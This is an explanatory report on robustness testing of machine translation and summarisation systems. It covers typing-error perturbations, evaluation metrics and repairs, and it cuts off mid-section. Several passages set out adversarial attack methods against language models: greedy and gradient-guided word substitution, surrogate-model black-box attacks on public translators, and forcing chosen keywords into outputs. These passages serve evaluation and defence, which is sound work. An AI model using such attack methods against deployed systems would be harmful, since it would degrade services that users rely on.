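# Robustness testing of summarisation and machine translation systems: common failures and how to fix them

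## How the two kinds of system work and what a robustness test is

Machine translation systems convert text from one language into another, and automatic summarisation systems produce a short text that keeps the main content of a longer one. Both now use the same neural-network designs, and people use both on text that nobody has prepared for a machine, such as chat messages with typing errors, scanned forms, web pages with invisible characters, or news articles that reach their main point in the sixth paragraph.

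A robustness test checks whether a system's output stays good on text of this sort. The tester makes a controlled change, called a perturbation, to an unaltered input, called the seed text, and compares the outputs before and after. A perturbation is meaning-preserving if a reader would expect essentially the same output from the changed text, as when two letters are swapped inside a long word. A system that translates clearly worse after such a swap has a fault, even if its average score on a standard test collection is high.

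### Tokens, dedicated models and prompted language models

A neural network operates on numbers, so a program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens and gives each token a number. In older systems the tokens were whole words from a fixed vocabulary, and any word outside it, including most misspelt words, became the same "unknown" token. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) tested models of this type, with a vocabulary of 40,000 words, alongside models that use subwords, which are frequent fragments of words. Subwords largely remove the unknown-word problem, but a misspelling can still change how a word is split. A tokeniser might cut the French word "directement" into "direct" and "ement", but the misspelt "dierctement" into "di", "erct" and "ement". The model then receives a different and longer sequence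 of numbers, even though a reader would still recognise the word. Michel and colleagues therefore rejoined the tokens of each sentence after altering it and split it again, so that the model received the tokens that a real typing error would have produced.

A dedicated translation model usually consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each source token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The decoder then produces the output one token at a time. At each step, it uses the encoder's vectors and the output so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program picks one. This repeats until the program picks an end marker. Developers train the model on sentences paired with their translations. To build a summarisation model, they can train the same kind of model on documents paired with summaries.

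This design causes some faults. Each token depends on those before it, so an early mistake can spread through the rest of the sentence. Some token is also always the most probable next one, however garbled the input, so the decoder will normally produce fluent-looking text where a human translator would ask what the writer meant.

A prompted large language model (LLM) is a general model trained to continue text. It receives one sequence of tokens, the prompt, which contains both an instruction ("Translate the following text into English") and the source text. The model's continuation is the translation. With a different instruction, the same model summarises. Because the source text has no separate input, only the layout of the prompt and the model's training distinguish it from the instruction. Many LLM systems also select each token partly at random, so two runs on the same text can differ.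 A tester should therefore run the seed text several times before attributing a changed output to a perturbation.

The boundary between the two designs is not sharp. The Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, describes a family of models that specialise in translation but also follow instructions about style, glossary and layout. General LLMs, for their part, have brought in problems of their own. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, name two: wordy output and output in the wrong language. (WMT is the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose "shared tasks" are open competitions on common data.)

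### What surrounds the model in a product

Several ordinary programs sit between the user and the model. A cleaning step may remove markup, unify different encodings of the same character and delete invisible characters. A splitter cuts long text into pieces that the model can take, often sentences. The splitter can cause errors itself. If it treats the full stop in "Dr. Weber" as the end of a sentence, the model receives "Dr." and "Weber" in separate pieces. For an LLM, a prompt template adds the instruction to each piece. After the model has run, output checks may compare the length of the output with that of the source, identify the output's language, or confirm that it contains all the numbers from the source. Finally, the product joins the pieces back together.

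The source text that reaches the model often contains codes or errors as well as plain prose. Text for a computer game contains formatting tags and placeholders, which are codes that the game later replaces with a player's name or a score. A single broken tag can break the game, according to the Tencent team. Translation of images starts with optical character recognition, which misreads characters, drops text and cuts lines in the wrong place.

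Some systems also run the model many times for one sentence. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) prompt an LLM to refine its translation repeatedly, then have LLMs compare the resulting candidates in pairs and vote for the best. This can eliminate a bad candidate, but it cannot help if a perturbation has made every candidate bad.

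A perturbation can affect a model differently from the product built around it. The product's cleaning step may remove an invisible character before it does any harm, while its sentence splitter may turn a missing full stop into an error that the model alone would never have made. Testers who can store the text after each step can find where an error began, but those who test a public website see only the input and the final output.

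### Types of failure

The table below uses one invented source sentence, the French "Le docteur Martin n'ouvrira pas le cabinet le 14 mars." A correct translation is "Dr Martin will not open the practice on 14 March."

| Failure | Invented output | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | "Dr Martin will not open the cupboard on 14 March." | "Cabinet" has the wrong sense |
| Omission | "Dr Martin will not open the practice." | The date is missing |
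| Hallucination | "Dr Martin will not open the practice on 14 March because of a strike." | The source mentions no strike |
| Wrong name or number | "Dr Martin will not open the practice on 24 March." | A patient would come on the wrong day |
| Off-target output | "Le docteur Martin n'ouvrira pas le cabinet le 14 mars." | The source comes back untranslated; output in, e.g., German would also count |
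| Repetition | "Dr Martin will not open the practice the practice the practice the practice" | The output is stuck in a loop |
| Task switch | "Thank you for letting me know. Shall I book another day?" | The system replies to the message instead of translating it |

The categories overlap. A wrong date is also a mistranslation, but it has its own row because it is fluent, easy to miss and harmful, and because a simple program can look for it. Summaries fail in much the same ways, with misstated claims instead of mistranslations. Every summary leaves things out, so an omission is a failure only when the summary should have included the missing content.

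### The parts of a test

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which presents a software library for robustness tests, divides an attack on a language system into four components. A transformation produces possible changes to the text, constraints rule out those that alter it too much, a search method selects from the rest, and a goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, uses the same scheme. Any robustness test has these parts, plus a seed text, which is the original text to be changed. In this report, a "perturbation" is the product of a transformation, and an "oracle" is whatever determines that an output is wrong.

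Suppose the seed text is an English sentence of 20 words. The tester replaces words with near-synonyms (the perturbation), but allows only the ten closest substitutes for each word and leaves names and numbers alone (the constraints). If all 20 words can be changed, there are 200 ways to alter a single word. There are 1,140 ways to choose three words and 1,000 combinations of substitutes for each choice, so changing three words gives 1.14 million different sentences. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) uses the term "search space" for the set of all texts that the perturbation can produce and the constraints allow.

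Translating a million versions of one sentence is impractical, so most attacks test only some of them. A greedy search tries all 200 single changes and keeps the most damaging, then repeats this with the 190 changes still possible, and then with 180, which takes 570 translations in total. It can miss changes that do harm only in combination. A variant that needs fewer translations first deletes each word in turn to see how far the output score falls, then tries changes to the words in order, starting with the one whose deletion lowered the score most. Half of the 16 published attacks in Morris and colleagues' library search this way.

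A tester can apply perturbations at random or search for ones that make the output worse. Random typing errors show roughly what ordinary users will experience. A perturbation chosen because it makes the output worse is called an adversarial attack. It shows how bad the output can get within the constraints, but its success rate is a poor guide to how often users will meet the fault.

Constraints only approximate a judgement about meaning. Michel and colleagues limited one of their attacks to the ten words whose vectors were closest to the original word's, assuming that words with close vectors are related. But in the question "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the attack replaced "pourquoi" with "interrogez" ("interrogate"). A translation of the altered question should differ from the original translation, so a test that counted the difference as a fault would wrongly penalise the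 system.

### Access to the model

The search methods a tester can use depend on their access to the model. In white-box testing, the tester can see the model's internals and compute a gradient, which estimates how much the model's error would grow if a word's vector shifted slightly in a given direction. The tester can use the gradient to rank all substitutions at every position without running the model on each one. Michel and colleagues chose their perturbations this way.

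In black-box testing, the tester has access only to the system's inputs and outputs. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) divides this into soft-label and hard-label cases. In the soft-label case, the system also returns probabilities, so the tester can see when a change makes the model less certain without changing the output. In the hard-label case, the system returns only the final output. Most public translation services are hard-label, and each attempt uses a query. The earlier hard-label methods that Wang and colleagues ran for comparison needed an average of between about 4 and 57 queries per text on the Google, Alibaba and Baidu translators.

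Their own method can work with a single query to the target system. It trains a surrogate, a separate model to which the tester has full access, on a small set of texts labelled by the target. It then searches for perturbations on the surrogate and sends only the final result to the target. (The single query evidently excludes those used to label the surrogate's training texts.) White-box access is more efficient for finding weaknesses in a model, but black-box testing covers the whole product, including cleaning and output checks.

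### Why it is hard to tell that an output is wrong

In classification the oracle is trivial. Morris and colleagues give the example of a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative. It labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence and "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100%. The meaning is the same but the label changed, so the program is wrong, and a line of code can detect the error.

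Translation has no such short list of labels. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) describes the number of possible outputs as almost infinite, and Wang and colleagues treat translation as classification with an unlimited set of labels. "The meeting has been moved to Friday" and "They have postponed the meeting until Friday" may both be acceptable translations of one sentence. If a typing error makes the system switch from one to the other, that is not a failure, even though hardly a word is in the same place. "The tablets are safe for children" and "The tablets are not safe for children" differ by a single word but have opposite meanings. An oracle that compares wording will wrongly report a failure for the first pair and may well miss the error in the second.

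The choice of oracle also affects how robust a system appears. Cheng and colleagues concluded that models which generate text are intrinsically more robust than the well-studied image classifiers. But one goal of their attack was to produce an output that shares no word with the original, which is much harder than changing a classifier's label. A translation can become dangerous with far fewer changes.

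Testers use several substitutes for human judgement. They can score an output against a reference, which is a human-written translation or summary, or use a score that needs no reference. They can also use a language model as a judge, or check a metamorphic relation, which is a relation that should hold between the outputs for two related inputs.

### The metrics

BLEU counts how many of the word sequences in the output also occur in the reference, and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. It counts only exact matches, so a synonym or the same word with a different ending is not a match.

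chrF does the same with sequences of characters, and combines precision (the share of the output's sequences that occur in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output). The usual version gives recall more weight. A word with the wrong ending still earns partial credit, which suits languages with many inflected forms.

COMET is a neural network that takes the source, the translation and the reference, and predicts the score a human rater would give. The widely used version, COMET-22, was trained on human ratings from earlier WMT competitions. COMET can give a good paraphrase a high score, but as a trained model it also misses some errors.

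Quality estimation scores a translation from the source and the output, without a reference translation. CometKiwi, a relative of COMET, does this. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, prompts open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters for scores, error labels and suggested corrections. An organisation can run models of this size itself, so confidential text stays in-house. Quality estimation matters more as references become scarce. The WMT (2026) scoring task guarantees references for only some language pairs, and these are machine translations that people have corrected or that people or programs have selected.

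An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score an output or label its errors. Tencent's judge, TransRubric, receives the source, the translation, the instruction and, if there is one, a reference. It lists each error with its type and severity and gives a score from 0 to 100. This approach is based on human annotation. In the MQM scheme, as Lavie and colleagues describe it, annotators mark each error, and the score is the total penalty, generally one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

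A list of errors is more useful in a robustness test than a score, because it shows what failed. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), Google Translate's entry for the WMT25 evaluation task, has one model that predicts a score and another that marks the faulty words. Marking the words is harder than predicting a score. According to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the best systems at WMT25 reached 9–13% on a measure of overlap with human markings, while human annotators reached 47%.

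A tester needs to check both what a summary claims and what it leaves out. Overlap with a reference summary, which the ROUGE family of metrics measures, is a poor test of whether the claims are true. Suppose an article reports that a council voted nine to six against closing the library, and the reference summary is "Council votes to keep library open". The false summary "Council votes to close library" shares four of its five words with the reference, so it scores higher than the accurate "Councillors turned down the closure plan, nine to six", which shares only one. A check for faithfulness instead tests whether the source supports each statement in the summary. It doesn't test for omissions, so it would pass "The council held a vote", which is faithful but tells the reader almost nothing.

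### When does a perturbation count as a success?

Michel and colleagues start from the problem of the altered question above. A worse output shows a fault only if the input has kept its meaning, so they measure both sides. Source similarity, from 0 to 1, compares the perturbed text with the seed text. The damage to the output is the relative drop in its score against the reference:

drop = (score before − score after) / score before

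If the score stays the same or rises, the drop is set at 0, never below. The attack succeeds if

source similarity + drop > 1

If a translation's score falls from 60 to 36, the relative drop is 24/60, or 0.4. If the perturbed source has a similarity of 0.85 to the seed text, the sum is 1.25 and the attack succeeds. If the similarity is only 0.5, the sum is 0.9 and the attack fails, although the output is just as bad. The sum must exceed 1, which is the same as requiring drop > 1 − source similarity. The output must therefore lose more of its score than the source loses in similarity.

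The drop is measured as a fraction of the original score because some language pairs are easier than others. French–English translations tend to score higher than Czech–English ones, so they have more points to lose. A ten-point loss is a drop of 0.17 from a score of 60 and 0.25 from a score of 40.

The sum is too lenient when similarity is very high. If a perturbation changes one letter in a long sentence and similarity is 0.98, a drop of 0.03 is enough for "success", and a harmless change of wording in the output can cause that. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both numbers and using the sum only when a single figure is needed. Setting a minimum drop would also help.

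The criterion also depends on which metric is used. Michel and colleagues chose chrF for both sides because it agreed better with human ratings than BLEU did. They report that 90% of the French sentence pairs that raters considered essentially equal in meaning had a chrF above 78 out of 100. This doesn't justify using 78 as a cut-off, because the figure doesn't measure how many pairs with different meanings also score above 78. Deleting a "not", for example, changes the meaning but leaves nearly all the characters in place.

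Two of their examples, both French sentences with swapped or doubled letters, illustrate the criterion. In "Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès", misspelling three words reduced an already poor English translation to "de plus." Source similarity was 0.81 and the drop was 0.84, which add up to 1.65, so the attack clearly succeeded. In "C'était en Juillet 1969", misspelling two words changed the translation from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969." Because the sentence is so short, the two errors lowered source similarity to 0.54. The drop was 0, probably because the reference begins with "This is". The attack therefore counts as a failure, with a score of 0.54, even though the translation lost the month and most French readers would have understood the misspelt sentence.

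## Typing errors in text to be translated

Typing errors are the easiest perturbation to produce, and they rarely change what a reader understands. Published results have changed more for typing errors than for any other perturbation. In 2017, one wrong letter per word made the output of leading translation systems useless. In 2024 tests on text with just as many errors, GPT-3.5's score fell by only a few points, while small models built for translation still failed.

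### The tests of 2017

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested three systems that processed parts of words. Nematus split words into subwords, char2char read and wrote single characters, and charCNN kept the word as its unit but computed each word's vector from its letters. Each system translated transcripts of TED talks into English.

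Two of the four kinds of synthetic noise scrambled the letters of whole words, while the other two look more like typing errors. "Swap" exchanged two neighbouring letters inside each word of four letters or more, so that "noise" became "nosie". "Key" replaced one letter in each word with one next to it on the keyboard, as in "noide".

For natural noise, Belinkov and Bisk collected real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit histories and from essays by language learners. They then replaced every word in the test text that had a recorded misspelling with one of its misspellings. This altered about 40% of the words in the French and German texts and half in the Czech. The table gives the BLEU scores for German to English.

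| System | Clean text | Swap | Key | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| char2char | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| Nematus | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 10.7 |

A BLEU score of 0.6 means that the output had almost nothing in common with the reference. Commercial systems also did worse. Natural errors cut Google Translate's score on the German text from 38.7 to 18.6. These figures describe a stress test rather than ordinary use, where nobody misspells every word.

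### How one wrong letter changes the tokens

A misspelt word, like "dierctement" for "directement", tends to fall apart into more and shorter pieces. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, measured this as the average number of tokens per word. For English text with keyboard errors, the average rose from 1.25 to 2.71 with the tokeniser of a small translation model, and from 1.24 to 2.23 with that of GPT-3.5. Even deleting letters made the token sequence longer. The short pieces occur in thousands of unrelated words, so each one tells the model little about the meaning. (A look-alike letter from another alphabet has the same effect, although the word still looks right on the screen.)

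Translation models that work with characters are still vulnerable to typing errors. The filters in charCNN, for example, respond to particular sequences of letters. Swapping two letters to turn "noise" into "nosie" replaces all three of the word's three-letter sequences ("noi", "ois" and "ise") with different ones ("nos", "osi" and "sie").

Belinkov and Bisk also tried a model that averages the vectors of a word's letters and so ignores their order. It scored 27.5 on the German text whether or not the letters were out of order. But that is 7 points below charCNN on clean text, since averaging discards useful information by giving words like "dog" and "god" the same vector. With keyboard errors, which bring in a letter that does not belong to the word, its score fell to 3.3.

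### Does training on artificial errors help with real ones?

The obvious fix is adversarial training, which here means misspelling the source text in the training data and leaving the translations unchanged. When Belinkov and Bisk retrained charCNN this way with keyboard errors, its German score on keyboard errors rose from 6.4 to 33.3, nearly the level of clean text. On natural errors, the retrained model scored 13.9, slightly below the original model's 14.0, and none of the mixtures of synthetic errors they tried raised that score above 15.6.

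Training on natural errors raised the score on text with such errors to 34.6, but lowered the score on clean text from 34.8 to 25.8. The gain also somewhat overstates how well the model would handle a new user's errors. The misspellings in the training and test texts came from the same list, so the model had already seen many of the test errors during training.

Of about 40 German errors examined, about a third followed pronunciation, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third left out a letter. None of the four synthetic error types followed pronunciation or left out letters, which helps to explain why they were poor preparation.

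Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, came to the opposite conclusion using a different method. They left 60% of the training words unchanged and gave each of four errors a 10% chance: deleting, inserting or substituting a letter, or swapping two. They generated new errors each time a sentence appeared in training and used natural errors only for testing. These are their BLEU scores for German to English.

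| Share of words with a natural error | Trained on clean text | Trained with synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 |
| 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 |
| 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 |

At the highest error rate, the training recovered half of what the German model had lost, compared with 28% for French and 21% for Czech. At an error rate of 2.4%, which is closer to what a careful writer produces, it raised the score by only 0.2 points, and on clean text it lowered the score by 0.7. Whether the training is worthwhile therefore depends on how many errors users make.

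Karpukhin and colleagues then left one type of error at a time out of the training data. Without deletions, the score at the highest error rate dropped from 23.3 to 15.0, and without insertions it dropped to 18.8. Leaving out swaps made almost no difference (23.1), so these drops cannot be explained only by the smaller amount of noise. They suggest that deletions and insertions change the distances between letters, which forces the model to rely less on exact positions.

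Karpukhin and colleagues also used a newer network design and far milder noise than Belinkov and Bisk, who put an error into nearly every word. The comparison of error types within one system is still good evidence that synthetic errors can prepare a model for real ones if they include the operations found in real errors.

The benefit did not extend to Reddit posts. Between English and French, the same training lowered scores by half a point in one direction and raised them by half a point in the other. Such posts contain fairly few typing errors. They differ from standard text more in their new words, names, emoticons and abbreviations, such as "catho" for "catholique", and random deletions do not teach a model what those mean.

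### Larger models and the COMET slope

Peters and Martins re-examined the question using four kinds of system. The OPUS models are small dedicated translators, each trained from scratch for one language pair. NLLB is a larger dedicated model that covers 202 languages. Tower is an LLM tuned for translation, and GPT-3.5 is a general-purpose LLM from OpenAI.

Peters and Martins used FLORES-200, a standard collection of sentences with reference translations, and misspelt between 10% and 100% of the words in one of four ways: swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter, doubling a letter, or hitting an adjacent key. They scored the translations with COMET, using the original text, without the typos, as the source so that the scores reflected how well each translation matched what the writer had meant.

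To reduce each series of scores to one number, they fitted a straight line to the losses. Let x be the share of misspelt words and y the change in COMET from the clean score. The line has to pass through zero, because with no errors there is no change, and its slope is then

slope = sum of (x × y) / sum of (x²)

Two invented systems that both score 88 on clean text show how this works.

| Share of misspelt words (x) | System A: COMET | System A: change (y) | System B: COMET | System B: change (y) |
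|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 0 | 88 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 83 | −5 | 87 | −1 |
| 0.50 | 78 | −10 | 83 | −5 |
| 0.75 | 73 | −15 | 75 | −13 |
| 1.00 | 68 | −20 | 63 | −25 |

For both systems the products add up to −37.5 and the squares to 1.875, which gives a slope of −20. Peters and Martins read the slope as the number of COMET points a system would lose if every word had an error. A does lose 20 points in that case, but B loses 25. The difference at low error rates is more important. With a quarter of the words misspelt, A loses five points and B only one, so B is much the better choice for ordinary users. The slope is useful for ranking systems, but a tester should also look at the scores for low error rates.

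The table gives the slopes for English to French.

| System | Parameters | COMET on clean text | Swap | Deletion | Doubling | Adjacent key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 0.23 billion | 87.7 | −71.0 | −64.3 | −47.4 | −73.4 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 88.1 | −21.8 | −21.6 | −3.6 | −25.1 |
| Tower | 7 billion | 88.8 | −18.7 | −18.6 | −2.9 | −27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | unknown | 88.8 | −4.5 | −7.3 | −1.3 | −8.2 |

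OPUS is about one point behind the best system on clean text, but the difference between them is very large on misspelt text. A standard test on clean text would therefore show little reason to choose one over the other. None of the three open systems was trained specifically for robustness.

Size explains only part of this. M2M, another multilingual translator with 1.2 billion parameters, suffered nearly as much from swaps as OPUS did, while a version of NLLB with 1.3 billion behaved much like the larger NLLB. Peters and Martins do not settle the cause. The strongest system, GPT-3.5, also varied by translation direction. Its slope for swaps was between −3.8 and −6.8 in seven of the eight directions, but −20.9 from Korean to English.

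The outputs also went wrong in different ways. As the number of typing errors rose, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English from misspelt French, even where translation quality fell. A user who can't read the source would have little reason to suspect a mistranslation.

From English to German, the systems rank in the same order on errors that people really make as in the synthetic test. Peters and Martins took social media posts for which annotators had written corrected versions. About 7% of the words in the English posts were non-standard, a far more realistic error rate than the synthetic test's. They translated both versions and, since there were no reference translations, used the quality-estimation metric CometKiwi to score both outputs against the corrected source. Leaving the spelling uncorrected lowered the score by 6.5 points for OPUS, 2.7 for NLLB, 1.7 for Tower and 1.2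 for GPT-3.5.

A better test would use posts that have a corrected version and a reference translation. Peters and Martins knew of no such collection, but one existed. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) describes RoCS-MT, which contains 1,922 English sentences from Reddit, each with a hand-standardised version and translations into five languages. Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *RoCS-MT v2 at WMT 2025*, corrected and re-annotated the collection and used it to test the systems entered in that year's competition. A tester can translate both versions of a sentence and score the two translations against the same reference, which isolates the effect of the spelling.

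### Imitating human typing

Randomly generated typos differ from the ones people make. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a typo generator that follows the keyboard layout of each of 12 languages. It picks long words more often than short ones and never alters the first letter. Each wrong letter comes from the key immediately left or right of the correct one, and the generator swaps two letters only if they are typed with different hands. It leaves numbers alone because altering them would change the meaning.

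Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language whether the errors in a sentence looked natural. In English, participants judged the errors natural in 10 of 15 MulTypo sentences on average, compared with 4.8 of 15 sentences with random errors that ignored the keyboard. The exception was Arabic, where participants slightly preferred the random errors.

They tested 18 open models on several tasks, including translation of FLORES-200. For one of these models, the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, they compared three sources of errors in English, German, French and Hindi. They don't name the metric used for the translation scores, so the scores can safely be compared only with others in the same table.

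| Source of the errors | 10% of words | 40% of words | 70% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MulTypo | 35.35 | 31.39 | 29.68 |
| Same operations, ignoring the keyboard | 35.47 | 30.16 | 24.21 |
| Edits from Wikipedia's history | 35.20 | 28.12 | 22.47 |

At a 10% error rate, the source of the errors makes almost no difference. At 70%, MulTypo's errors do the least damage, which Zhao and colleagues suggest is because the models' training text already contained similar errors. The Wikipedia edits do the most damage, but some of them replace a word with one that has a different meaning, and in those cases a changed translation is not a mistake.

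MulTypo also covers only slips on a physical keyboard, not the errors people make when they are unsure of a spelling. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025), which studies errors in the prompt, has a separate generator for spelling errors. The generator is based on research into native speakers and learners, and 60% of the wrong vowels it produces are confusions between "a", "e" and "i". A test that uses only keyboard slips will probably overestimate how well a system works for its users.

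Typing errors harmed translation from English less than translation into English. For the other two model families, Qwen and OLMo, the difference was clearest with languages such as Armenian and Georgian. In translation into English, the errors are in a language for which the models have had much less training text. Adding more example translations to the prompt raised the scores but did not reduce the loss from errors.

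The evidence conflicts on whether instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes translation more robust to typing errors. Zhao and colleagues found that tuned models often lost as many points as their untuned versions, or more. In *From SALAMANDRA to SALAMANDRATA*, Garcia Gilabert, Liao and colleagues (2025) repeated Peters and Martins' test from English to Spanish with a 7-billion-parameter translation model. When every word contained an error, the tuned version's relative loss of BLEU was 18 to 21 percentage points smaller than the untuned version's. The results may differ because this model was tuned largely on translation and related tasks, and because the loss was measured as a share of the score on error-free text. Zhao and colleagues compared absolute losses, which can be larger for a tuned model if it starts from a higher score.

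### Newer models and other scripts

Tests from 2026 cover newer models but bear less directly on typing errors. In one experiment, *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) randomly changes subwords and scores the translations from 0 to 1 with xCOMET, a metric related to COMET. From English to Czech, NLLB fell from 0.89 to 0.66, Gemini 3 Flash from 0.95 to 0.84 and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 0.94 to 0.81. Such changes can turn a sentence into nonsense, so the size of a drop is weak evidence of faults. The comparison between systems is more informative, with NLLB losing about twice as much as each of the four LLM-based systems.

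Korean remains difficult. Its letters, called jamo, combine into syllable blocks, so a wrong letter changes the whole block. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that errors in single jamo lowered Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's and Qwen3-235B's scores on exam questions more than missing spaces did. Although the study didn't test translation, this finding is consistent with GPT-3.5's weak result from Korean to English.

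Typing errors in Japanese and Chinese need a different test. People usually type the sound of a word and choose the characters from a list, so a slip can produce a correctly written but wrong word, which a spelling checker that looks for unknown words would miss. MulTypo leaves Chinese out because it is typed this way. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026), most research on typing errors still concentrates on English.

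### Comparing the repairs

The three main ways to reduce the damage are to train on misspelt text, correct the spelling before translation, or switch to a larger model. To correct spelling, Peters and Martins tried JamSpell, a fast checker that considers only a few neighbouring words, and mT5, a neural network they trained to rewrite misspelt sentences.

| Repair | Gain on misspelt text | Cost | Effect on clean text | Source |
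|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on synthetic errors | German: 10.9 BLEU with 39% of words misspelt, 0.2 with 2.4% | Retraining, with access to the model | Between −0.7 and +0.3 BLEU | Karpukhin and colleagues |
| JamSpell | With keyboard errors in every word, raises chrF against the seed text from 46 to 78 | Small: over 10,000 tokens a second on a laptop | Loss of less than 0.5 COMET | Peters and Martins |
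| mT5 corrector | Over 40 COMET for OPUS with at least half the words misspelt; much less for NLLB and Tower | A second model with 1.2 billion parameters | Loss of at most 0.11 COMET | Peters and Martins |
| Larger model instead of OPUS | English–French slope for swaps improves from −71 to between −22 and −4 | More computation for every translation | Gain of 0.4 to 1.1 COMET | Peters and Martins |

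The gains from correcting the input and from using a more robust model are not additive. Correction made GPT-3.5 slightly worse even on misspelt text, because the model already coped with most errors and the corrector introduced some of its own. Correction makes most sense for a small model, such as one that has to run on a phone, or for a closed model that only its developer can retrain.

The effect of spell-checking the input depends on the language. When Belinkov and Bisk ran text with natural errors through Google's spelling checker and accepted the first suggestion each time, Google Translate's score rose by 6.4 BLEU points for German but fell by 1.1 for Czech. Czech words have many inflected forms, and the checker often offered a long list of them.

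On Reddit posts, both correctors made translations worse, lowering the COMET scores of all four systems by at least one point from English to French. With Tower as the translator, mT5 improved 29% of the sentences but made 35% worse, while JamSpell improved 9% and made 24% worse. Further training on Reddit posts with good translations worked better, adding 1.9 points for OPUS and 1.7 for NLLB.

Names probably cause some of this harm. *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task* (2019) lists names of celebrities and politicians among the difficulties of the Reddit collection, along with jargon such as "downvote". A corrector trained on other text can mistake a rare surname for a misspelling of a common one. If it changes "Ms Baler" to "Ms Baker", the translation will contain the wrong name. Peters and Martins did not count altered names, so we cannot tell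 from their averages how often this happens.

If a spelling corrector wrongly changes a word before translation, quality estimation will not catch the error by comparing the translation with the corrected text, since the two agree. The product therefore has to keep the original text and check the translation against it. It can also exempt names and numbers from correction, or translate both versions and use the corrected one only where it scores clearly better. Tests of the corrector should include correctly spelt rare names, which it should leave unchanged.

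## Word changes chosen by search to break a translation

Adversarial attacks that search for the most damaging word changes appear to do more harm than random typing errors. In an attack published in 2025, replacing words with synonyms cut the BLEU score of Alibaba's English–Chinese translator by 64%. Some of that loss is probably harmless, because a reworded sentence can have a correct translation that shares few words with the reference. Two methods from 2026 rewrite sentences more freely and expose real mistranslations. However, they often change the meaning of the original sentence, so they can't show that a translator fails when the meaning stays the same.

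### How the search works

Take the invented sentence "The landlord must repair the boiler before winter", and suppose its translation scores 60 against a reference. A greedy black-box search goes through these steps:

1. Rank the positions. Delete each word in turn, translate the rest and note the score. If the score falls to 35 without "repair" and to 42 without "boiler", begin with "repair".
2. Propose replacements from a thesaurus or from words with similar vectors, such as "fix", "mend", "restore" and "wreck".
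3. Discard any replacement that breaks a constraint. A check on the similarity of the two sentences should remove "wreck".
4. Translate the sentence with each remaining replacement and keep the one with the lowest score, say "mend" with 48.
5. Go on to "boiler" and repeat, until the score has fallen far enough or the search has used up its permitted changes or queries.

The result depends heavily on the third step. Suppose the candidates for "boiler" include "furnace", which heats air rather than water and so needs a different translation. A random test would pick such a word occasionally, but a search will pick it almost every time the constraint allows it, because changing the meaning reliably lowers the score.

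With white-box access, the tester can avoid most of these translations. One run of the model forwards and one backwards give a gradient for every position in the sentence. The effect of a single replacement is then approximately

change in error ≈ (vector of new word − vector of old word) · gradient at that position

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let the old word's vector be (0.2, 0.5) and the gradient (3, −1). For a new word with the vector (0.6, 0.4), the difference is (0.4, −0.1) and the estimated increase in error is 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.3. For another with the vector (0.1, 0.1), it is −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1, so the first word looks far more damaging.

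For a sentence of 20 words and a vocabulary of 40,000, the formula ranks about 800,000 single replacements. But it assumes that the error changes linearly, which is accurate only for tiny changes, and replacing a word is rarely one. Attacks therefore use the gradient to shortlist replacements and then run the model on the resulting sentences.

Deletion is the black-box substitute:

influence of a word = score of the full sentence − score without the word

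This takes eight translations for the landlord sentence. It shows where a change will damage the translation but not which word to put there, so the tester also has to translate the sentence with each candidate word.

Published attacks have searched for word changes both with and without gradients. Seq2Sick (Cheng and colleagues, 2018) used gradients and could also force a chosen keyword into the output of a translator or summariser, often by changing only one or two words. Morpheus (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) needs no gradients. It changes only the inflections of words, as in "the landlord repair the boiler", which resembles the English of many second-language speakers and usually leaves the meaning clear. TransFool (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) used gradients, with a language model to keep the altered sentence fluent. Its sentences also caused errors in translation systems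 other than the one used to create them.

### The attack on Google, Alibaba and Baidu

Wang and colleagues attacked the three public translators with the surrogate method described earlier, which runs nearly all of its search on a separate model. They used English sentences from OPUS-100, a public collection of translated text, and had the translators render them in French and Chinese.

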